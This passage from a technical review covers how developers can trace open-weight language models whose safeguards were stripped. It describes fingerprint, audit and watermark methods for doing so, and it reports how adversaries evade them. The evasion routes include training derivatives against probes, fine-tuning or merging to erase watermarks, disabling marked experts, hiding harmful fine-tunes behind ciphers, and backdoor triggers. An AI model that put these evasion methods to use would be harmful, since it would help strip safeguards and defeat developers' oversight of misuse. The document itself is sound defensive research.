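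The 41 fine-tunes were ordinary public models whose makers presumably had no interest in hiding the models' origins. They show that the traces survive normal use, but not how well the test would work against someone trying to defeat it.

### Secret prompts and secret probes

The developers of two other descent tests did study opponents who know the method. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, introduce LLMPrint, which needs the original model's weights but only answers from the suspect. The developer picks pairs of words, *w*⁺ and *w*⁻. For each pair, a computer searches for a prompt that makes the original model slightly more likely to begin its answer with *w*⁺ than with *w*⁻. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the model's scores for the two words, the search minimises

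−log σ(*z*⁺ − *z*⁻) + α|*z*⁺ − *z*⁻| + β*R*,

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the model prefers *w*⁺, and the second keeps the preference slight. *R* is a penalty for prompts where the rest of the vocabulary outweighs *w*⁺, and α and β set the balance.

Chauvin and colleagues also used near-ties between tokens, but to detect any change at all. LLMPrint can use near-ties to recognise altered models because it uses about 300 prompts and tolerates some changed answers. It counts how many of the original's token preferences the suspect shares, and reports a match if the count is well above the usual level for unrelated models.

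The team tested LLMPrint on 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantised versions of five models. When the suspect model's token probabilities were available, it recognised 90% to 97% of the fine-tuned derivatives, depending on the original model, with false alarm rates of at most 0.6%. With only the model's text output, it recognised 87% to 96%, with false alarm rates of at most 1.5%. The derivatives it missed had usually become much less capable. Finding the prompts takes about 60 hours on one graphics processor, and checking a suspect model takes 14 seconds with token probabilities or 28 minutes without them.

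An opponent who had the secret prompts and word pairs could evade LLMPrint completely, while one who knew only the general method could hide almost none of the derivatives. But each test reveals the prompts to the chatbot's host, so a developer who expects to check the same host again may need new ones. The prompts also look odd enough that a filter for improbable text blocked about a fifth of them, though the rest were enough for the test to work.

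Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compare what happens inside two models as they read the same text. After each layer, a model holds a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which the next layer changes. Let *h*<sub>*l*</sub> be the hidden state after *l* layers, with *h*₀ as the state before the first. Their method, TrFP, records three things at each layer:

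- the size of the change relative to the current state, ‖*h*<sub>*l*+1</sub> − *h*<sub>*l*</sub>‖ / ‖*h*<sub>*l*</sub>‖;
- how much this relative change differs from the previous layer's;
- the total distance from the start, ‖*h*<sub>*l*+1</sub> − *h*₀‖.

The developer repeats this for 200 short texts, the probes, and standardises the results. The similarity between two models' results ranges from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as evidence of shared descent. TrFP made no mistakes on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The related pairs averaged 0.89 and the unrelated ones 0.25. However, all the models came from seven families, so the 672 unrelated pairs amount to far fewer than 672 independent cases.

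A simpler comparison of the hidden states themselves would be misleading. REEF, an earlier method, scored every unrelated pair above the same 0.5 threshold. Tang and colleagues trace part of the problem to REEF's measure of similarity, which gave a score of 0.976 to two unrelated sets of random numbers when there were 200 samples with 8,192 numbers each. Even with a corrected measure, unrelated trained models scored between 0.61 and 0.80. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models can behave more like each other than like their own derivatives if their training data is similar. A developer who accuses someone because two models are similar could easily be wrong.

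Tang's team also trained derivatives to evade TrFP, assuming an opponent who knows the whole method but not the developer's probes. Similarity fell almost to −1 on the opponent's probes but stayed above 0.5 on the developer's. Training harder for evasion mostly damaged the model. Although LLMPrint and TrFP plant nothing in the model, they therefore still depend on a secret against an informed opponent, much as a watermark depends on its key.

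### What did the fine-tuning change?

Descent tests can't distinguish a stripped model from a translation tool built on the same original. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes a method that looks for harmful changes by comparing the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models. Despite its name, the method doesn't involve canary tokens. Parekh considers an attacker who mixes a few harmful examples into otherwise harmless training data so that the resulting model passes ordinary safety tests.

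The method uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Some features correspond to recognisable things, such as a subject or a style of formatting. Parekh trains the autoencoder on the original model and then calculates a score for each prompt *x*:

Δ*h*(*x*) = *h*<sub>tuned</sub>(*x*) − *h*<sub>base</sub>(*x*)

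*S*(*x*) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δ*h*(*x*))))‖².

Enc breaks the difference between the two hidden states into features, and mask zeroes the ones that mainly reflect style and formatting. Dec turns the remaining features back into a hidden state, and the score is its squared length. The auditor averages the score over 10 to 30 prompts and compares it with the score of a fine-tune known to be harmless. Nobody has to label examples as harmful or read the model's answers.

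In the main experiment, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice and varied the share of harmful examples. Even at 1%, the score separated contaminated from clean models perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. A comparison method that checked the model's answers for harm detected nothing until the share reached 7.5%. The AUC stayed at about 0.5 after harmless fine-tuning on a legal persona and after training on random tokens, so the score doesn't react to every change.

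According to the paper's summary, the result at 1% holds for four architectures, but the detailed tests on the other three used 5% or 10%. The four models had between 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. Three reached an AUC of at least 0.95, while SmolLM2-1.7B reached only about 0.82 because its scores varied much more even after clean fine-tuning. A small LoRA adapter also made detection harder, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.86 on Qwen. This is a serious weakness because people often use LoRA to remove safeguards.

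The main result is also odd, because the gap between clean and contaminated models grew only from 3.3 standard deviations at 1% harmful data to 3.7 at 20%. One would expect twenty times as much harmful data to move the model considerably further, and Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share assumes it does. The score may reflect some other difference between the two sets of training runs, so an independent replication would be valuable.

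Even if the result holds up, the harmful examples were bad medical advice rather than compliance with dangerous requests, so the experiments do not test safeguard removal directly. The suggested alarm threshold allows false alarms on up to 2.5% of clean models, which is a lot when most derivatives are clean. The threshold also depends on a harmless fine-tune for comparison, and no single one could represent 100,000 different Gemma variants.

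### Reading the difference between the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights themselves. Their method, WeightWatch, subtracts the original's weight matrix from the fine-tuned one and splits the difference into simple pieces, ordered by size:

Δ*W* = *W*<sub>post</sub> − *W*<sub>base</sub> = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is a direction in which fine-tuning has shifted the layer's output, and σ<sub>*i*</sub> is the size of the shift. The idea is that the largest shifts correspond to the main behaviours the model has learned. WeightWatch takes the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer. It records how strongly the model's internal signals line up with each direction during normal conversations, then flags any later conversation in which they line up unusually strongly or weakly.

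The team tested this on backdoored models that refuse harmful requests unless the user includes a secret trigger. Across nine kinds of backdoored model, WeightWatch flagged 56% to 100% of the triggered answers and raised false alarms on about 1% or fewer of normal conversations. It worked better on LoRA models than on fully fine-tuned ones. One likely reason is that a LoRA adapter adds the product *BA*, so the difference has at most *r* pieces and the top 20 may contain all of it.

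WeightWatch can also help an auditor work out what an unknown fine-tune was for. The auditor reads the conversations that line up most strongly with the main directions. In the research model OLMo, many of these conversations were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and Zhong and Raghunathan traced them to a dataset used in OLMo's fine-tuning. A developer could presumably look for lost refusals the same way, by including harmful requests in the sample, but their experiments covered backdoors, unlearning and ordinary instruction training.

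The method only reveals behaviour that appears in the sampled conversations, so a backdoor stays hidden if nobody uses its trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also acknowledge that someone who knows the method could evade it by disguising the weights, though they think a comparison with the original would expose the disguise.

### An auditor that reads the training data

The most flexible approach is to give the whole job to an AI agent. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes such an agent for companies that let customers fine-tune closed models on company servers. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, could question the original and fine-tuned models, run a set of 330 harmful requests, write code and read the customer's training data. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

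The team audited eight kinds of harmful fine-tune and five harmless ones, 20 times each. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a 1% false alarm rate. Many of the attacks were well hidden. In one, the model had learned a cipher and gave harmful answers only to encoded questions. The agent worked out the cipher from a few training examples, wrote a harmful question in it and found that only the fine-tuned model answered it.

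The developer of an open-weight model usually can't see the data that someone else used for fine-tuning, and without it the agent did far worse:

| What the agent could use | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| The data, questions, and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
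| All tools | 56.2% |

These figures probably understate how well an auditor would do on open-weight models. The attackers in this study had to get past a company's checks, whereas someone who strips a downloaded model for private use has no reason to make it behave well on standard tests. Claude Sonnet 4 is also old by now, and a newer model might investigate better.

The exact percentages are fragile. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm. When the team allowed no false alarms, the detection rate with all tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. When they kept the 1% false alarm rate and removed only the ability to write code, the detection rate fell to 4.2%, which seems too large a drop for one tool to explain.

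Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. The agent sometimes noticed that harmless training data had slightly weakened a model's refusals. Egler and colleagues had labelled these models harmless because nobody intended any harm.

### What the developer can get hold of

The methods need very different kinds of access, and this decides which of them are useful for open-weight models.

| Method | What the developer needs | Where it fails |
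|---|---|---|
| Independence test | Weights of both models | Chatbots on websites; imitations trained from scratch |
| Training-order test | Ordered training records; the suspect's token probabilities, or a very large number of answers | Missing records; some small models after heavy fine-tuning |
| LLMPrint | Original weights; the suspect's answers | A host who has learned the prompts |
| TrFP | Hidden states of both models | Chatbots on websites; an opponent who has learned the probes |
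| CANARY | Hidden states of both models; a harmless fine-tune | Small LoRA adapters; models whose scores vary widely |
| WeightWatch | Weights of both models; sample conversations | Behaviour missing from the sample; disguised weights |
| Auditing agent | Answers from both models; the fine-tuning data | Most open-weight derivatives, because their data is private |

If someone publishes a stripped model for download, a planted mark adds very little because the developer can get the weights. The independence test establishes that the model descends from the developer's, and the developer can then run the refusal test on a private computer, where no host can interfere with the answers. CANARY and WeightWatch would be most useful for changes that a refusal test misses, such as a backdoor.

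The training-order test or LLMPrint could replace the watermark in identifying the model behind a website's chatbot. CANARY and WeightWatch are no help, because the host keeps the weights and hidden states private. That leaves the developer with the refusal test, which the host may have prepared for.

Planted marks have their clearest advantage when the developer has only a piece of text. MarkTune could usually detect its mark in a single passage of 200 tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried to identify a model's text from traces of the training order alone, by counting phrases the text shared with early and late training data. With 640,000 tokens from an unaltered Pythia model, the typical p-value was 0.3, and they needed about 19 million tokens to reach 0.0003.

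A more successful test retrained copies of the original model on reshuffled data and checked whether the text was unusually probable under the model trained on the data in its real order. For OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of 0.001, though the results varied widely. In experiments on much smaller models, this test stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1% as much data as the original training used.

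## Whether an adversary who knows the scheme can train the watermark out

A planted mark can identify a single passage of text, which unplanted traces rarely do, but only while the mark is still in the model. An adversary could find the mark and remove it, or keep training the model until it fades. A secret key makes the mark very hard to find but does much less to prevent fading. The value of a robust watermark therefore depends largely on how much training it takes to remove the mark and which adversaries would do that much.

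### What the adversary knows

People who alter a marked model may know very different amounts about the mark:

- An unaware user fine-tunes the model for some other purpose and has never heard of the mark. Most people who make derivatives are probably in this position.
- An informed adversary has the published weights and knows how the scheme works, but has neither the key nor an unmarked copy of the model.
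- Someone with an unmarked copy can compare the two sets of weights and see exactly what the developer changed.
- Someone with the key can run the developer's own test in private, as often as they like.

The best evidence on what a key protects comes from te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?* Their scheme, WoE, is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A secret seed selects three experts and a green list, and the developer trains only those three experts to favour green tokens. To test a text, the developer runs it through a private copy of the marked model and notes the positions where the three experts are active. If *H* green tokens follow those positions, and the unmarked model would have given green tokens a probability of μ<sub>*t*</sub> at position *t*, the test statistic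 is

*Z* = (*H* − Σμ<sub>*t*</sub>) / √(Σμ<sub>*t*</sub>(1 − μ<sub>*t*</sub>)).

In Qwen3.6-35B, the three marked experts are among 1,020 candidates. An informed adversary can guess which ones they are but can't check the guess, because the test requires the green list. None of the three methods tried for identifying marked experts from the weights alone ranked one higher than 17th of 104 candidates in OLMoE or 26th of 169 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Disabling all the candidates brought detection below 1%, but lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by five to six percentage points and more than doubled the perplexity of the text. Disabling a random half left detection at 62% and 55%.

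An unmarked copy defeats this protection, as te Lintelo and colleagues acknowledge. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) make the same point about their watermark, which is in the model's last layer, and rule out using it on any model whose original weights are already public. GaussMark has the same limitation. Many developers publish a base version of a model alongside the assistant version, and they would presumably have to mark both, since most of the two versions' weights are nearly identical.

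The developer is worse off still if the adversary has the private detector. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting marked passages with the detector, and detection fell from 92% to 3%. A single rewrite without the detector reduced it to 32%. The test involved editing text, not weights, but it shows why the developer can't hand out the detector freely.

### Why ordinary training wears a mark away

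Training on ordinary text corrects a model's wrong predictions, and a green-list watermark is a small, deliberate error in the predictions. Suppose the model gives token *v* the score *z*<sub>*v*</sub> and the probability *p*<sub>*v*</sub>, and that *v* really comes next with frequency *q*<sub>*v*</sub> in the training text. The average gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the score is

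∂*L*/∂*z*<sub>*v*</sub> = *p*<sub>*v*</sub> − *q*<sub>*v*</sub>.

Training on ordinary text lowers a token's score when the model gives the token a higher probability than its share of that text in the same context. In a context where green tokens make up 25% of ordinary text, a watermark of strength δ = 2 raises their share of the model's output to 71%. The gradient summed over the green tokens is then 0.71 − 0.25 = 0.46, so training pushes their scores down, by less and less as the gap narrows, until the shares match. The person doing the training doesn't need to know which tokens are green, or even that a green list exists.

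When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a marked Llama-3-8B on ordinary text, the mark almost disappeared, but it survived fine-tuning on text that carried the same mark. They also calculated the direction in which a small change to the weights would weaken the mark most, and measured how far ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics moved the weights in that direction. Most of the movement was unrelated to the mark, but its overlap with that direction was still 160 to 440 times what a random direction would give.

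A fine-tuned model might keep the mark in a slightly changed form that the original detector misses. To check, the team refitted the detector to a model fine-tuned on mathematics for 1,500 steps. This raised detection only from 17% to 29%, compared with 92% before fine-tuning, so most of the signal had gone.

### The 2025 baseline

Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, whose group also developed the French watermark, had already run the standard comparison in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (February 2025). They planted five watermarks in Llama-2-7B, altered the watermarked models in various ways, and had each altered model continue news articles, producing 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table shows the share of passages in which they detected the watermark at a 5% false alarm rate.

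| Mark | Before | Full, web text, 500 steps | LoRA, web text, 500 steps | Full, maths, 500 steps | LoRA, maths, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 99% | 35% | 76% | 75% | 99% |
| Green list in selected weights | 99% | 34% | 72% | 87% | 99% |
| GaussMark | 99% | 48% | 86% | 69% | 97% |
| Noise in the output bias | 98% | 24% | 94% | 67% | 98% |
| Distilled KTH, another text watermark | 81% | 9% | 14% | 18% | 58% |

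Full fine-tuning on web text ruined all five watermarks within 500 steps. A score of 9% is barely above the 5% expected for unmarked text, although KTH was already weak before training. After LoRA training on mathematics, the other four were almost as easy to detect as before, still scoring 95% to 99% after 2,500 steps. Each figure comes from only 100 passages, so a result such as 35% could easily be nine points too high or too low, but the gap between the two kinds of training is far larger.

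The two extremes differ in both training method and data, and both matter. Replacing web text with mathematics, while still adjusting every weight, left the four better marks at 67% to 87% instead of 24% to 48%. Keeping the web text but training with LoRA left them at 72% to 94%. LoRA trains fewer parameters, so it is less able to undo the developer's changes.

The choice of training data matters because training corrects a model's predictions mainly in contexts similar to that data. The test passages were continuations of news articles, which resemble web text but not algebra. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the maths-trained models on mathematical text, the watermarks were significantly weaker. A developer should therefore test for the watermark on subjects that the suspect is unlikely to have trained on.

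Quantisation hardly affected the four better marks, and pruning hardly affected the three of them it was tried on, because both operations are designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Merging the marked model with the unmarked original weakened the marks much more. A roughly equal blend left the distilled green list at 50% and GaussMark at 68%, and a blend dominated by the original left both close to chance. Removing a mark by training did not seem to reduce fluency either. After 2,500 steps of full training on web text, perplexity for the distilled green list had fallen from 6.6 to 5.5.

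Planting the watermark with more than two hundred times as much text made it only somewhat harder to train out. The team marked GPT-2, a small, old model, using about 9 billion tokens of training text instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning, detection was 84% instead of 73% when the fine-tuning used web text, and 91% instead of 66% when it used mathematics.

### Schemes designed to last longer

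Several later schemes treat fading as the main problem. Xue and colleagues address it in two ways with OpenMark, the watermark in their study. They let the pattern of favoured tokens adapt to what the model can easily learn, and they train the model to resist the most harmful changes. The second part works through the training objective, which minimises

*L*<sub>sim</sub>(θ) + β [ *L*<sub>anti</sub>(θ) − *L*<sub>anti</sub>(θ − α*g*/‖*g*‖) ].

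*L*<sub>sim</sub> is small when the model reproduces the watermark. *L*<sub>anti</sub> measures how far the model is from one with the opposite preferences, and *g* is the gradient of *L*<sub>anti</sub>. The bracketed term is the damage that one small step of length α in the worst direction would do to the watermark, and β sets how much this damage counts. When the bracketed term is kept small, small changes to the model's weights do the watermark little harm.

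Fine-tuning weakens OpenMark's watermark, though more slowly than it weakens older ones. After 300 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector still recognised 70% of OpenMark's 200-token passages at a 5% false alarm rate, and after 1,500 steps it recognised 37%. The figures for the best older schemes in the same test were 48% and 23%. At a 1% false alarm rate, OpenMark's figures fell to 43% and 17%. The developer can make the mark more durable by using more text to plant it. Using 160 million tokens instead of 64 million raised detection after 1,500 steps from 37% to 72% at the 5% rate, but it also raised the marked model's perplexity from 4.2 to 5.3, against 3.6 for the unmarked model, which is a noticeable loss of quality for every honest user.

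These percentages can't be compared with the February 2025 baseline because the base models and training settings were different. Both studies tested a distilled green list under full fine-tuning on the same mathematics dataset, at the same false alarm rate, but detection was still 75% after 500 steps in the earlier study and only 48% after 300 in Xue's. The differences in model and training settings seem to matter about as much as the choice of watermark.

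In WoE's test, the adversary knows the scheme and retrains the model with LoRA on a public collection of web text. After 1,000 steps, the mark was still detected in 60.4% of 300-token texts from OLMoE and 65.5% from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, at a 1% false alarm rate. Detection fell much further for adapted versions of older marks under the same training, to 17% and 19% for the distilled green list and 39% and 37% for GaussMark. Most of the drop in WoE's detection rate came in the first 500 steps, after which the rate levelled off. This is an impressive result, but the amount of training in a step varies. If WoE used the same batch size here as for planting the mark, 1,000 steps covered about 4 million tokens at most. In the tests of OpenStamp, 2,500 steps covered 60 million.

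The adversary also gains little by training a new model to imitate WoE's output. The team trained an ordinary Llama-3-8B, which has no experts, on 40,000 texts from each marked model. The detector recognised 79% and 81% of the resulting models' output. The independence test would miss such imitations.

For OpenStamp, Bakshi and colleagues changed the model's last layer so that the meaning of the preceding text determines which of 254 green lists the model favours. They then used LoRA to fine-tune marked models on Alpaca, a common dataset of instructions and answers, as an ordinary user might. At a 1% false alarm rate, the test still detected every news-style passage from Llama-2-7B, but only 70% of its answers to instructions. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 99.8% and 45%. The distilled green list was detected in only 9% of Llama's answers to instructions. When the team simulated someone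 trying to train the watermark out with web text, all the watermarks faded, OpenStamp's most slowly.

They also considered an adversary who discards the marked layer and trains a replacement. After 800 million tokens, perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. As with disabling WoE's experts, it is hard to remove the part that holds the mark without badly damaging the model, but easy to wear the mark down through ordinary training.

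Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, tackle the weakness against merging. During planting, they repeatedly blend the model being trained (weights θ) with the unmarked original (weights θ₀), using a random proportion *a*,

θ<sub>*M*</sub> = *a*θ + (1 − *a*)θ₀,

and train θ so that the blend θ<sub>*M*</sub> carries the mark. This raised detection after one common type of merge by 25 percentage points on average. It did not solve the problem of fine-tuning. After training on German or mathematics, detection at a 1% false alarm rate fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the new subject, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects. The second range is a warning against relying on subjects outside the fine-tuning data, because here the damage clearly spread. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant,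 so it resembles the models that people strip more closely than Llama-2-7B does.

### One passage or a thousand

The French watermark has the best record. Gloaguen and colleagues embedded it in three assistant models, then fine-tuned each on two general question-and-answer datasets and one mathematics dataset, using both LoRA and full training. They detected the mark in every test. Then, acting as an informed adversary, they fine-tuned the models on French conversations, the kind of text that carries the mark. This weakened the signal in each answer, but they still detected the mark every time.

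Two trigger fingerprints did badly in the same tests. One, which had 1,024 secret questions, was detectable in only one of the 18 models fine-tuned on the three ordinary datasets. Xu and colleagues had found the opposite, that distilled watermarks fade faster than trigger fingerprints. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the test for the French mark adds up faint traces from 1,000 answers, whereas a secret answer that the model has forgotten adds nothing to the test for a trigger fingerprint.

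| Scheme | Further training | Text per test | False alarm rate | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French watermark | LoRA and full, four datasets | 1,000 answers | None on unmarked originals | 100% | 100% |
| OpenMark | Full, maths, 1,500 steps | 200 tokens | 5% | 99% | 37% |
| OpenMark | Full, maths, 1,500 steps | 200 tokens | 1% | 92% | 17% |
| WoE | LoRA, web text, 1,000 steps | 300 tokens | 1% | 92–95% | 60–66% |
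| OpenStamp (Llama-2-7B) | LoRA, instructions | One answer or passage | 1% | Nearly 100% on news | 100% on news, 70% on instructions |
| Merge-resistant mark | German or maths | One passage | 1% | About 98% | 15–25% on the new subject, 28–40% elsewhere |

A developer who can question a chatbot could pool its answers with any of these schemes. Suppose WoE detects 60% of single texts and has a 1% false alarm rate. By requiring at least three detections in ten answers, the developer would recognise a marked model about 99% of the time and wrongly flag an unmarked one about once in 10,000 tries. OpenMark detects only 17% of single texts, but with a threshold of eight detections in 100 answers, the developer would still recognise a marked model more than 99% of the time and wrongly flag an unmarked one about once in 120,000 tries.

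This arithmetic assumes a 1% false alarm rate for the chatbot. te Lintelo and colleagues found false alarm rates of up to 5.5% when the model always chose the most probable next token. At that rate, an unmarked model would reach eight detections in 100 answers almost one time in five. The developer would therefore have to calibrate the test on many unmarked models under many settings before accusing anyone.

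The fading matters most when the developer has only one piece of text. There, 17% means missing five passages out of six.

Hwang and colleagues measured the damage that the French mark does to French prose. Gloaguen and colleagues concede that the mark also depends partly on secrecy, because a host who learns which subject or language carries it could refuse all questions in that subject or language.

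### A proof and its assumptions

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) proves that its watermark is unremovable under certain assumptions about what the adversary knows. The watermark is in the output bias, a list of one number per token that the model adds to its scores at the last step. The developer adds a random number ε<sub>*v*</sub>, with standard deviation σ, to the bias of each token *v*. The model then writes tokens with a high ε slightly more often, and the developer tests a text for the watermark by averaging ε over its tokens.

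Roughly, the theorem is that an adversary who can't distinguish the noise from the rest of the bias can't remove it without badly damaging the model. A short calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose the adversary changes the bias by a list of numbers *d*, chosen without any knowledge of ε. To cancel the mark, the change has to satisfy

⟨*d*, ε⟩ ≈ −‖ε‖² ≈ −*n*σ²,

where *n* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. But for a blind choice of *d*, the left side is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖*d*‖. It is unlikely to be large enough unless ‖*d*‖ is about *n*σ, which is √*n* times the length of the noise itself. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so a blind change would have to be about 180 times as large as the mark. The model would be useless long before then.

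Gloaguen and colleagues describe the adversary in this work as random, which is a weak assumption because anyone with a collection of ordinary text can do better than random changes. The text shows how often each token should occur, so training on it lowers the probability of the tokens that the noise has raised. In their tests, detection of this mark fell from 98% to 24% after 500 steps of full training on web text. LoRA left the bias unchanged, but detection still fell to 62% after 2,500 steps, presumably because other weights learned to compensate.

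Current models such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral also lack the output bias that the proof is about, as Xue and colleagues point out. A developer would have to add one, and anyone could then switch off this obvious extra component. Even if every model had an output bias, the mark would favour the same tokens in every context, and Bakshi and colleagues warn that an adversary can work out such fixed preferences from the model's output. GaussMark avoids the architectural problem by putting the noise in weights that every model has, but its detection rate fell to 48% in the same web-text test.

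OpenMark also includes a theorem that limits how much any sufficiently small change to the weights can harm a mathematical stand-in for the mark. The theorem does not cover the detection rate, and it assumes that the training works as intended. According to the paper, no mark in the weights can survive unlimited modification, since a user can overwrite every weight.

### Careless and informed actors

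Removing safeguards takes very little training; the early studies used around a hundred examples. If each has 500 tokens and the model goes through them ten times, it trains on half a million tokens. The first 500 steps in the OpenStamp web-text test covered about 12 million, or 24 times as many. Someone removing safeguards will also often use LoRA, which weakens marks less than full training does, and the data will consist of harmful requests and answers rather than a cross-section of the web. This suggests that a mark would usually survive, at least on everyday subjects, and that the developer could identify derivatives made by people who don't know about the mark or don't care.

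This is an inference, because none of these studies of fading trained a marked model to comply with harmful requests. The closest evidence is the Paladin study, in which fine-tuning on untagged phishing emails badly weakened one version of the tag and hardly affected the others. That fits the argument, but it also shows that even a short fine-tune can seriously damage a weak mark. The evidence doesn't cover direct editing of the weights. A green-list mark might survive such editing well, because there is no ordinary text to push the green tokens down, but the edit could accidentally disturb the weights that carry the mark.

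An informed adversary can continue training after removing the safeguards. This appears to take little compute, at least for small models. Xue and colleagues needed about six hours on one high-end graphics processor to plant a watermark in an 8-billion-parameter model, using between 2,000 and 5,000 training steps. A similar amount of plain training should take no longer, because it doesn't need a second model as the teacher. The model may also lose little of its usefulness. In the WoE study, a harmless LoRA fine-tune of 600 steps lowered average benchmark accuracy by 1.1 points on OLMoE and 1.3 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, although accuracy in mathematics fell more.

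An adversary without the secret key still can't tell when to stop training, because they can't check whether the watermark is gone. The developer may be able to pool a thousand answers and detect a mark too faint to find in one. A cautious adversary would therefore have to train for much longer than the single-passage results suggest, and might still stop too early. But the published fading curves give a rough idea of how much training is enough, and an adversary with a lot to lose can train well beyond that.

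A host who serves the model to others can also try to evade detection without training. In September 2025, Nasery and colleagues reported that hosts who knew the scheme had evaded most of ten fingerprint schemes with little loss of the model's usefulness.

Robust watermarks therefore seem likely to catch careless actors but not determined ones. They are still useful if most people who fine-tune a model without authorisation do no more than they have to, as is common among people who get around other security measures. They are much less useful against a criminal business that depends on not being traced, because it can spread the cost of a few hours' training to remove the watermark over all its customers.

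### Why honeywords do better

Honeywords work against a thief who knows the scheme only if the thief can't get the secret and the defender sees every guess. A watermark can meet the first condition, but in several schemes the secret includes the unmarked weights as well as the key, and some developers published those weights years ago.

The second condition fails however good the mark is. Unlike a thief with 20 passwords, who has to choose one and risk an alarm by logging in, someone with a marked model never has to choose. Training alters the whole model at once on a private computer, where the altered model is immediately useful. The closest equivalent to trying all 20 passwords is disabling every WoE expert that might carry the mark, which the adversary can do unobserved, with a worse model as the only drawback.

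Watermarks have an advantage over passwords in that an adversary without the key can't test for the mark, whereas a thief can sometimes test stolen passwords offline. The developer could lose this advantage by offering detection as an online service, as Bakshi and colleagues suggest. The service would help the public identify marked text, but it would also let an adversary check whether further training had removed the mark. The developer would at least see the queries, much as a website sees logins, and could limit them or require users to identify themselves.

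### An experiment that would settle the dispute

The existing studies leave out the change that matters most, and they use different models, data and false alarm rates. A decisive experiment would plant several watermarks, each with several keys, in the same recent assistant model. It would first confirm that the marked versions refuse harmful requests as reliably as the original.

One team would then produce a large set of derivatives. Some would be harmless fine-tunes like those people publish every day, and others would have their safeguards removed by a short fine-tune or a direct edit, with no attempt to hide the mark. A second team, which knows the scheme, would produce the rest with a fixed budget for further training and earn a reward for each derivative that escaped detection. Some members of the second team would also get an unmarked copy of the model, to measure how much the scheme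 depends on keeping that copy private.

The developers would have to set their detection thresholds in advance, using unmarked models that are not used again in the test. They would report detection separately for single passages and for pooled answers, at a false alarm rate of 0.1% or lower, because stripped models are a small minority of derivatives. The attackers could sensibly be held to TamperBench's limit on lost capability, which is a tenth of the model's knowledge score.

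The important result would be how detection changes as the adversary spends more on removing the watermark. If pooled detection stayed high until the model lost more than a tenth of its usefulness, the watermark would work even against adversaries who know the scheme. If detection vanished after a few hours of extra training, the watermark would work only against people who didn't try to remove it. The second outcome seems more likely for small models. The outcome for the largest models is harder to predict, because extra training costs more and these studies tested few models of that size.

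## Who would see an alarm and what it would prove

The weights send no alert, so even a mark that no training could remove would be useless until someone tested the right model for it. A developer's chance of learning about a stripped model therefore depends on what its maker does with it. The maker may publish the weights, run the model as an online service, let only its text become public, or keep everything private.

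### Where an altered model comes into view

Published weights are the easiest to check, because the developer can test them for the mark and anyone can run the independence test and the refusal test on their own computer. These tests don't show who else has downloaded the file or what they use it for.

The number of files is the main obstacle. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, estimate that installing one language model for testing takes ten minutes or more. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing open-weight models, had about 700,000 language models in June 2024, so installing them all would have taken over 13 years on one machine, or about seven weeks on a hundred. Descent tests, which compare two models, take less work. Casper and colleagues describe each comparison as needing little computation, although working out the family tree of a whole platform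 would take millions of them. A developer needs far fewer, because it only has to compare each upload with its own releases.

If a company offers the model only through a website, the developer can still test its answers for the mark and then run the refusal test. Outsiders can run only the refusal test. Neither the developer nor outsiders can tell whether the host changed the weights or only wrote a system prompt that gets around the refusals.

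Lin and colleagues' investigation shows that a host's model is hard to identify without a mark. They found 188 web applications that appeared to offer uncensored text generation, and searched settings pages, users' discussions and network traffic for the names of the underlying models, but could identify the models behind only 65. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users, had renamed two open-weight models to hide their origin, and the team learned the real names from users' discussions. A fingerprint that works through ordinary questions might have identified some of the models behind the other 123 applications, if the models' developers had planted one.

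Sometimes only the model's output is available, such as the text of a fraudulent email. Anyone with the detector can test the text for a watermark, but they cannot tell whether the model's safeguards are intact without sending requests to the model itself.

Someone who strips a model and uses it only at home leaves nothing for others to test. This is easy to do with small models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of stripped models on public sites, found that 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop or a consumer graphics card.

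| What becomes visible | Tests that work | Who can run them | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Watermark, independence test, refusal test | Developer for the watermark; anyone for the others | Who uses the model, and for what |
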